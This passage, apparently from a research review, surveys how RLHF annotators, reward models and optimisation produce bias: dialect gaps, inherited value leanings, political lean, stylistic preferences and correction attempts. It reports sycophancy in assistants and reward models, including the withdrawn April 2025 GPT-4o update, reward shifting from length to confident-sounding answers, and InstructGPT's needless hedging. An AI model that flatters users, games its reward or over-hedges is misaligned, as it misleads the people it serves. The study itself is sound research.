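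For dialects, they used transcripts of a game in which one person gives hints and another guesses a secret word. The speakers were American, Indian or Nigerian, and the model had to guess the word from the transcript. The pretrained models did about equally badly with all three groups, guessing correctly around 5% to 8% of the time. Training on demonstrations then raised accuracy by different amounts, shown here in percentage points for two models built on Mistral:

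| Speakers | Mistral SFT | OpenChat 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| American | +29.3 | +36.3 |
| Nigerian | +20.3 | +27.9 |
| Indian | +15.2 | +20.3 |

The model improved for everyone, but most for Americans. The largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point before training to 17.1 points after. This is bias in the sense of unequal treatment, though the people who were treated less well also saw a large improvement.

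Most of the gap had already appeared when the models learned from demonstrations. Preference training added little to it, bringing a further significant gain for American English in Zephyr but no significant change in Starling. GPT-4, not people, made the preference judgements for these models, so human annotators could have influenced this step only through GPT-4's own training.

The developers had aimed to make English-language assistants, but the finished models also improved in other languages. They got better at reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested and did not get significantly worse in any. On a harder task, finding the answer to a question in a passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. Ryan and colleagues traced this difference to the demonstrations. About 13% of Tülu's were in languages other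 than English, although its developers had meant them to be English, whereas Zephyr's were 99.9% English. All four models got worse at finding answers in Bengali, which had only 71 of Tülu's roughly 1.3 million examples.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers with national surveys, using 245 questions asked in seven countries. Before alignment, Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, but the aligned version, Llama 2 Chat, was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Llama 2 was already closer to American opinion than to Jordanian or Chinese opinion, and after alignment the gap grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The gaps for Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

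Llama 2 Chat is the only one of the four chat models whose preference training used human judgements, so it would be the best model for studying annotators' influence. But Meta never released the version trained only on demonstrations, so no one can tell how much of the shift came from preference training. The chat models trained on GPT-4's judgements shifted in a similar direction, which suggests that the shift does not require human annotators, although GPT-4 had itself learned from human feedback.

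A bias in a reward model also doesn't always reach the language model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which has the best flag, and had Starling's reward model score 181 countries as answers. Its ranking closely matched how Americans had rated countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But the language model trained with that reward model did not pick up the ranking and stayed close to the other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions like these rarely came up in preference training, so the reward model couldn't change the answers. An audit of a reward model can therefore find a bias that users never encounter, at least until developers train on prompts that bring it out.

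### African American Language

Most studies of dialect test the finished language model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 17 reward models, comparing their scores for African American Language with those for what the paper calls White Mainstream English.

Researchers tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used grammatical and phonetic rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language. A fair reward model should rank the same answer higher in either version. Accuracy was lower on the translated text for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 for the worst models. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

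When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, a reward model correctly gave a higher score to the answer that refused. After the prompt was translated into African American Language ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"), the same model gave a higher score to the answer that gave out a PIN. If a developer trained a policy on such scores, people who write in African American Language could get a less safe assistant.

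The reward models also scored answers in mainstream English higher than the same answers translated into African American Language. Mire and colleagues measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the average gap between paired scores by how much the gaps vary. It ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, moderate to large by the usual conventions. Answers in mainstream English scored higher even when the prompt was in African American Language.

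This second finding is less certain than the first because it mostly disappeared with human-written text. On 2,365 pairs of such texts, six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference. The texts came mainly from social media and had no prompts, so they were a poor match for what reward models normally score. But the rule-based translations have problems too. In an earlier check, speakers rated the phonetic ones 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have been penalising awkward text as well as the dialect.

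It is also uncertain whether replying in mainstream English is unfair. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot using the dialect as less trustworthy than one using standard English. The drop in accuracy is a clearer harm, since hardly anyone would want a reward model to be worse at recognising good answers to their questions.

The study is limited evidence about annotators because it did not compare models before and after preference training or measure the leanings of the people behind the training data. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference datasets they examined, which offers a partial explanation. A reward model may be less accurate on the kinds of text that are rare in its training data, even if every annotator judged fairly. But earlier research found that annotators' beliefs and identities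 affect which posts they label as toxic, so prejudice remains possible. Deciding between the two explanations would require annotators to judge matched pairs of texts in both dialects.

### A taste for familiar text

The best evidence that annotators themselves are biased concerns style. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators tend to favour answers to which a pretrained model assigns a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Zhang and colleagues called this typicality bias. Comparing equally correct answers matters because very improbable text is often defective, and annotators would have good reason to reject it.

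Even a small taste for the familiar can noticeably reduce variety. Suppose annotators reward an answer for its quality, plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. For simplicity, let this be the same instruction-tuned model from which preference training starts. Substituting that reward into the closed-form solution gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × quality)

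For equally good answers, the quality term cancels, leaving only the base probability raised to a power. For example, three equally good openings to a story might have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.2, annotators would choose the first opening over the second only about 53% of the time, which would be hard to notice. At β = 5 the exponent is 2, and the policy would produce the first opening 66% of the time, up from 50%. At β = 20 the exponent is 5, and the figure reaches 92%. These values of α and β are only illustrative, but they show how a policy could lose most of its variety even though annotators never disliked the alternatives.

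A more accurate reward model would not help either, because the annotators' choices really do favor familiar text. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only measure this preference more precisely.

Measurements of trained models fit this account. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that training on demonstrations preserved variety, while DPO reduced it. After alignment, models gave answers with essentially the same meaning every time to between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. That uniformity may be harmless or even desirable for factual questions, but it is easier to see as a loss in fiction.

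Not all repetition comes from preferences, though. Hamilton and Mimno traced one recurring pattern in an open model's fiction, a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models' output is more varied than the human writing it is supposed to match, and that training on examples can correct both too little and too much variety.

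The results from Liu and from Zhang and colleagues together meet two of the three conditions, but in separate studies. One compares models across stages of training, and the other measures annotators' preference for predictable answers. Labelling instructions are also an unlikely explanation, since developers have little reason to tell annotators to prefer such answers. A direct test would measure this preference in one group of annotators and the loss of variety in a model trained on their choices.

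AI judges probably have a similar preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that models used as judges favor text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. In its own experiments, post-training made a model's writing more predictable but barely changed which text it favored as a judge.

### Whether annotators' circumstances affect their choices

All of this assumes that an annotator's preferences are fairly stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) questioned that assumption in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* by checking whether annotators agreed with themselves. They used two datasets with scales that run up to 100: PRISM, in which people score models' answers, and PluriHarms, in which they rate how harmful a prompt is. When one person had rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the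 PluriHarms pairs.

Some of the contradictions are hard to explain as changes of opinion. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person had given clearly different scores to an identical prompt and answer. They classified 57% as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference but had to enter a number anyway, and another 32% as preferences made up on the spot, such as two different scores for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

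In PluriHarms, these errors skewed toward rating prompts as less harmful, so they would not cancel out over many annotators. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

This does not show that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale itself may explain part of the relationship. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it when hiring.

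If stable traits don't explain why people contradict themselves, temporary conditions might. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for one such condition, strain from the work itself. They hypothesize that annotators who spend long periods reading about abuse, violence or self-harm may begin to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. A model trained on their choices would be unusually validating towards distressed users and slower to suggest practical help.

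A large workforce might not solve this problem. If a fraction f of judgements come from people under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the validating answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ, however many annotators there are. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50–50 choice becomes 53–47, which is a score gap of about 0.12 under the Bradley–Terry model. If the base model gave both answers equal probability, the policy would choose the validating one about 65% of the time at β = 5 and 77% at β = 10.

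Shared working conditions would make the shift harder to measure accurately. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, their judgements are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. The annotators would also tend to agree with one another, so the usual quality checks could miss the problem.

The audit has no data yet, and its values for f, δ and the correlation are illustrations. For the pilot study, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to test three versions of an open model, Tülu 3, on 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases. They predict that the validating style will be strongest on distressing prompts, whereas a general effort to make a model friendly should affect all topics about equally.

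Even a positive result from the pilot would not show that annotators' strain caused the model's style. GPT-4o, rather than human annotators, judged the new comparisons used to train Tülu 3, so the pilot mainly tests whether the measurements work. The most direct prediction is that annotators favour validating responses more as their exposure to distressing material increases. Testing this requires individual work records, which companies keep private.

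Evidence about working conditions is also indirect. Most reports of psychological harm concern content moderators and people who label unsafe material, not people who compare answers. In the InstructGPT survey, none of the 19 respondents disagreed that the pay was fair or that the work was enjoyable. The group was small and was answering the company that had hired them, but their replies show no sign of the strain the hypothesis assumes. The hypothesis is worth testing, but for now it should carry very little weight in explaining how any existing model behaves.

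### Shifts that developers ask for

Developers can reply that they chose many of these shifts themselves, that annotators mostly apply a policy, and that a model that changes in the intended direction is working as designed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Their instructions for the final evaluation said, for instance, that an answer should not assume "football" means American football or that "the president" means the American one. An annotator who followed these rules would move the ratings away from American assumptions, whatever their nationality.

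Instructions to annotators can also cause unwanted shifts. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say what would happen, although the pumpkin would very probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this excessive hedging arose partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what a model knows, so a study that ignored the instructions might have attributed the hedging to the annotators' own caution.

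Coyne argues that if annotators are there to extend the designers' judgement, complaints about an unrepresentative workforce are misplaced, because the designers chose the standard and are responsible for it. He also warns against presenting the decisions as those of independent annotators, since this appears to shift responsibility away from the company.

The reply works better for some projects than for others. Anthropic's early work on RLHF, as Coyne describes it, let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not remove people for disagreeing, so a shift in that model would be harder to attribute to written rules. Even detailed instructions leave gaps that annotators have to fill. OpenAI told annotators to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne points out that this leaves open whether to apply the company's idea of harm, the community's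 or their own.

The reply also doesn't cover every shift. It explains hedging well and could explain part of a political lean if the instructions covered contested topics, but it is less convincing for the preference for familiar text, or for a widening gap between American and Indian English that the developers probably never noticed.

When instructions are the cause, the remedy is also different and usually cheaper, because a developer can rewrite a rule without hiring anyone. To separate the two causes, a developer could randomly assign annotators different instructions, have them judge the same pairs of answers, and train a separate model on each group's choices. Differences between the models would come from the instructions, and any lean the models shared would need another explanation. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions affect the labels and the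 resulting model.

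## Biases that come from the reward model itself

A reward model's scores depend on both the human comparisons it is trained on and the language model it started as, which had already learned from an enormous amount of text. The comparisons determine some of the scores, and pretraining influences the rest. A bias that enters the scores through pretraining is an inherited bias. Developers can change the comparisons by hiring different annotators or rewriting their instructions, but this doesn't change what the model learned in pretraining.

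### Why comparisons leave so much open

Suppose that in every training pair, the preferred answer is one unit more accurate and also one unit longer. If the reward is

r = a × accuracy + b × length

then the score gap in every pair is a + b, and the labels can only fix that sum. A reward model with a = 1 and b = 0 fits the data exactly as well as one with a = 0 and b = 1. The first rewards accuracy and the second rewards padding. The difference only shows when a short correct answer competes with a long wrong one, and by then a policy may already be training on the scores.

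Real comparisons are less extreme, but they carry little information. An annotator often chooses between two flawed answers, and the label doesn't record the reason. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Using the text alone, all ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

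Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) measured how much reward models can differ when trained on the same preference labels. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then trained each copy five times on the same comparisons, which gave 25 reward models per task. On new pairs similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest model size, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

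When two reward models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Some of these disagreements could be near-ties. Even so, the chosen answers got clearly lower scores from reward models with other pretraining seeds than from those with the same pretraining seed as the model that chose them. If a different random seed can have this effect, a different company's pretraining data could plausibly have a larger one.

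### "Freedom" and "Love"

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They used exhaustive token search, a method several of them introduced in 2025. The researchers give a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and rank the results. Because the search covers every possible one-token answer, the results don't depend on which answers a policy happens to write.

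In the 2025 work, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

To see whether this was more than an anecdote, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They wrote 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For this larger test they scored listed words, not whole vocabularies. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value:

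- Agency concerns individual goals, with words like "success" and "skills".
- Communion concerns relationships, with words like "love" and "friends".

Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did as answers to "the best thing", while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For "the worst thing", the pattern reversed. This suggests that the models were not simply giving high scores to familiar words, since those words would then have ranked highly for both questions.

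The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, usually called a medium effect. The two families still overlap a great deal. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The contrast is also relative, because even the Llama-based "Freedom" models had more communion words, like "Love", than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

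A second dictionary, covering five moral concerns, gave less clear results. As answers to the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same for both questions, so they may reflect how familiar the words are rather than how highly the models value what they describe.

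### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If the reward models inherited the difference, the language models they were built on should already have it. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to the agency and communion nouns. Both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions showed the same split, even though the pretrained versions had not been trained on annotators' comparisons.

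They also turned the difference between two language models into a reward. DPO's implicit reward, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities, works for any pair of models and gives the reward that would turn the first into the second. The raw ratio is dominated by junk, though. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion scores ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. So the researchers weighted the ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

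score = ½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. A word that goes from 10% to 30% now scores about 0.22, while the junk token scores about 0.000000003.

On the "greatest thing ever" prompt, this comparison ranked "Freedom" first and "Love" second to last among more than 85,000 shared tokens. "Freedom" also ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size, so increasing size alone is unlikely to remove this difference.

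### How far more comparisons remove it

The ten public reward models differed in more than their starting point, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparisons and settings for both. One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 comparisons. They also took subsets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback.

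On Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. The source of the data made little difference, but the gap shrank as the number of comparisons grew. Largely offsetting the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

There were two exceptions:

- Reward models built on Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than those built on Gemma. On Skywork their gap with Llama did not narrow at all, and it remained after about 100,000 comparisons.
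- Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method deliberately preserves the underlying model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings, so they say little about how long the bias lasts under ordinary training.

OpenAI's early work on summaries and Google DeepMind's label-saving method both used well under 100,000 comparisons. If inherited bias fades mainly with the number of comparisons, methods that speed up learning by using fewer labels could leave more of that bias in place. But well-chosen comparisons might correct it faster than random ones. These experiments did not test selected comparisons, so they don't show which effect is larger.

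One-word answers are also a narrow test. Few users ask for the greatest thing ever, and most values show only in longer answers, where a model weighs one concern against another. Tokens differ between model families, which complicates comparison. The 2025 work found similar patterns when it searched for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens, still less than a sentence. The evidence also covers only reward models, and the study of countries and flags showed that a policy trained on a reward model doesn't always pick up its biases, especially if training rarely raises the subject.

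It is also hard to say which family is biased, because no fact makes "Love" a better answer than "Freedom". The experiments show that the same labels can produce different values in different reward models.

### A political lean from factual data

Political bias is harder to attribute to the reward model itself, because people usually blame the annotators for it. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024) tested whether a reward model could acquire a political lean when nobody had labelled any opinions.

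Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave higher average scores to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones. The test used 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. GPT-3.5 wrote the statements in each pair to be similar in style and length.

The researchers then trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets:

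- scientific facts
- facts about entities in Wikipedia
- TruthfulQA
- simple facts and falsehoods written by language models

With three sizes of Pythia, an open pretrained model, this gave 12 combinations. In 11 of them, the reward model scored left-leaning statements higher on average. The lean usually grew with model size.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was that political content might have slipped into the factual data. They found it in only about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of the other datasets, and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was that false statements might share wording patterns with right-leaning ones, such as more frequent use of "not". To check this, they trained a very simple model that used only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on the machine-written facts, so wording may explain that dataset, but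 it showed no clear match on the other three. Neither explanation was sufficient, so they left the source open.

Factual accuracy can't fully explain why reward models trained on truth lean left. Some left-leaning statements may be more accurate, for instance about climate change, and such a model ought to favour them. But among the models trained on facts, the lean was strongest on labour unions, where the dispute is mostly about values, and it reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

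The results would fit a lean inherited from pretraining, and Christian and colleagues offer their own work as evidence for such inheritance. But all 12 combinations used the same family of models. Training several families on the same facts would directly test whether the lean follows the family. The statements are another weak point, since GPT-3.5 may have written more persuasive ones for one side. The study does show that a left-leaning reward model isn't proof of left-leaning annotators.

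*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models also match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting a reward model towards a target group's preferences was not enough to fix this.

### What training on the labels changes

None of this means that comparisons have little effect. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used three measures to examine one reward model before and after it trained on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The model had already trained on three other datasets, mainly about the quality of writing and answers.

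A feature's imprint is the number of points it adds to the reward when the other measured features stay the same. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, and the researchers estimated each feature's imprint by regression. Before the reward model was trained on comparisons, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, as intended, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence still added 0.81 points after training, down from 1.40, so the comparisons reduced the model's preference for polished writing but did not remove it.

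Alignment resistance is the share of training pairs in which the reward model still scores the rejected answer higher after training. Training reduced the share of pairs ranked wrongly from 43% to 26%. The 26% includes 18% of all pairs that the model had also ranked wrongly before training and 8% that it had ranked correctly.

Not all of the 26% should be counted as failure by the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both times, but on only 34% of those it ranked wrongly both times. GPT-4 Turbo also rated 73% of all pairs as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness. Many of the human labels may be close to coin flips, and some may be mistakes. Two language models can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove the human labels wrong.

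Alignment robustness measures whether a reward model's rankings stay the same when the style of the answers changes. A language model rewrote 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and the share ranked correctly fell from 74% to 71%. Only a change in how positive the text sounded had a significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the preferred answer became less positive and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive. These effects are small, but the rankings should not have changed, because the meaning stayed the same.

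### Surface features

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) directly compared reward models' preferences with people's on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote it again without the feature, so that both versions carried any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

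Four reward models trained on Skywork disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Disagreement was above 50%, worse than chance, for vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, similarly found that human evaluators and leading reward models share strong biases towards lists, bold text, links and emojis. Annotators are therefore a likely source of the formatting biases.

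People's tastes explain the reward models' bias toward the other features less well. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated with winning at −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models, so people mildly disliked these features on average, while the reward models rewarded them.

The training data may explain this. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, which is a score gap of less than 0.2 under the Bradley–Terry model. They may have chosen those answers for other merits, such as expertise. In the controlled pairs, where the jargon came without those merits, people no longer favoured it but the reward models still did. This is a milder form of the problem with accuracy and length.

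Part of the 39.4% is human noise, since a majority of three people is not a very stable standard. The judges also came from the US and the UK and were not the people who labelled the training data. But random errors by the judges would tend to pull the human correlation towards zero, not turn a liking for these features into a mild dislike. The reward models' correlation of +0.36 is calculated from their own scores, so noise in the human judgements doesn't affect it.

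### Which biases yield to correction

To correct these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs. For instance, they added jargon to an answer that annotators had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep ranking it lower. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried a correction that needs no retraining. They studied five reward models, including the leader on a public benchmark. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, written h, before calculating a score. To find the part of h that tracks hedging, the researchers averaged h over answers that began "I'm not entirely sure", averaged it over the same answers stated directly, and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction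 p. They then removed it:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), then h_new is (0, 4), so the information in the first coordinate can no longer affect the score.

The correction reduced several biases. Before it, all five reward models scored a confident wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge, and hedging a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. Removing the direction reduced both problems, as well as errors related to length. In an older reward model, the length errors came from a bias toward long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

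Attempts to correct sycophancy were unsuccessful. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the model favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also lowered scores for agreeing with users who were right. The fifth bias involved writing style, with rewards rising or falling depending on how closely a text resembled the output of particular language models. Correlations averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. The researchers argue that no simple correction can remove this bias, because style is entangled with content.

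| Bias | Retraining on new pairs (change in disagreement with people) | Removing a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points | Not tested |
| Jargon | −17.1 points | Not tested |
| Length | −3.4 points | Reduced |
| List formatting | +4.7 points | Not tested |
| Penalty for hedging | Not tested | Reduced |
| Position of an answer in a list | Not tested | Reduced in three of five models |
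| Sycophancy | +3.8 points | Resisted |
| Style of particular models | Not tested | Resisted |

The two increases in the second column came from overcorrection. The reward models had favoured lists and flattery no more than people did, so training against those features made the models favour them too little.

Successfully correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty of 4 or 8 reward points for every 100 tokens. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. The reward model still rewarded confidence, and once longer answers no longer raised the score, sounding confident was an easier way to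 raise it.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can show whether correcting a reward model removed a bias or moved it, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. The policy will write different answers once the reward changes, and the new problem appears in those. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a moved bias. They recommend optimising at least two policies against the corrected reward and measuring several biases in the results.

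### What representative annotators could fix

Imagine a panel of annotators who perfectly represent the public, and suppose the public is evenly split between two kinds of answer. The correct score gap is zero. The reward model, though, starts with an inherited gap of d₀. Training for a limited time acts roughly like a spring that pulls the scores back towards where they started. With n comparisons and a spring of strength k, training minimises

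n × (average loss) + (k/2) × (d − d₀)²

For an even split, the slope of the average loss is σ(d) − 0.5, or about d/4 when the gap is small. Setting the total slope to zero gives

d = d₀ / (1 + n/(4k))

If k is 1,000, then 80% of the inherited gap remains after 1,000 comparisons and 25% remains after 12,000. The gap shrinks with every comparison but never reaches zero. The scores move toward a target set by the panel's makeup, and how close they get depends on the amount of relevant data.

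Only comparisons that bear on the difference count towards n. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons about recipes, code and homework might contain very few that compare independence with friendship. This simple model leaves out a lot, including how learning about one topic carries over to another, but it fits the narrowing that Christian and colleagues observed. It also suggests that collecting comparisons on the subjects where the reward model's starting point matters most would be a cheaper remedy than a bigger panel.

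Developers can find those subjects by training reward models from different language models on the same labels and seeing where they disagree. They can also combine the models' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than combining ones that shared a seed or using a single model. But the combination kept any error that all its members shared, such as rewarding long-winded summaries. Gemma and Qwen reward models both lean towards communion, so averaging their scores would keep that lean, however well the annotators represented the public.

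## How optimisation enlarges a small preference for agreement

A bias in a reward model affects users only if the policy learns it, and optimisation can make it much larger in the process. The best-studied case is sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied view when it is false or unsound. Researchers have measured sycophancy in annotators' choices, reward models' scores and trained policies, and a set of theorems connects the three.

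Agreeing with users is often correct. If someone says that unused muscle doesn't turn into fat, the model should agree. The most important evidence therefore comes from cases where the user is wrong.

### What annotators reward

Much of the case against human feedback comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

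To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public comparisons about helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected annotators' choices with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices, but the effect was small. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful answers.

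Sharma and colleagues then tested 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These conditions were difficult because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts and did not let the crowd workers look anything up.

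Newer data suggest that annotators' preference for agreement is real but modest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly each answer validated the user in three sets of human comparisons. One was Anthropic's. Another came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers to their own questions, and the third, Community Alignment, from annotators in five countries. The last column below leaves out ties:

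| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

Much of this agreement was appropriate. In Anthropic's data, preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones by 14.5 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships. The gap for such invalid claims varied widely between datasets. It was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

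Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. They also point out that a reward model could learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where agreement was justified, then apply that link where it isn't.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) found that the preference depended on the type of agreement. Across 1,404 requests for personal advice, preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

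### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users and, in the company's words, was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

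OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

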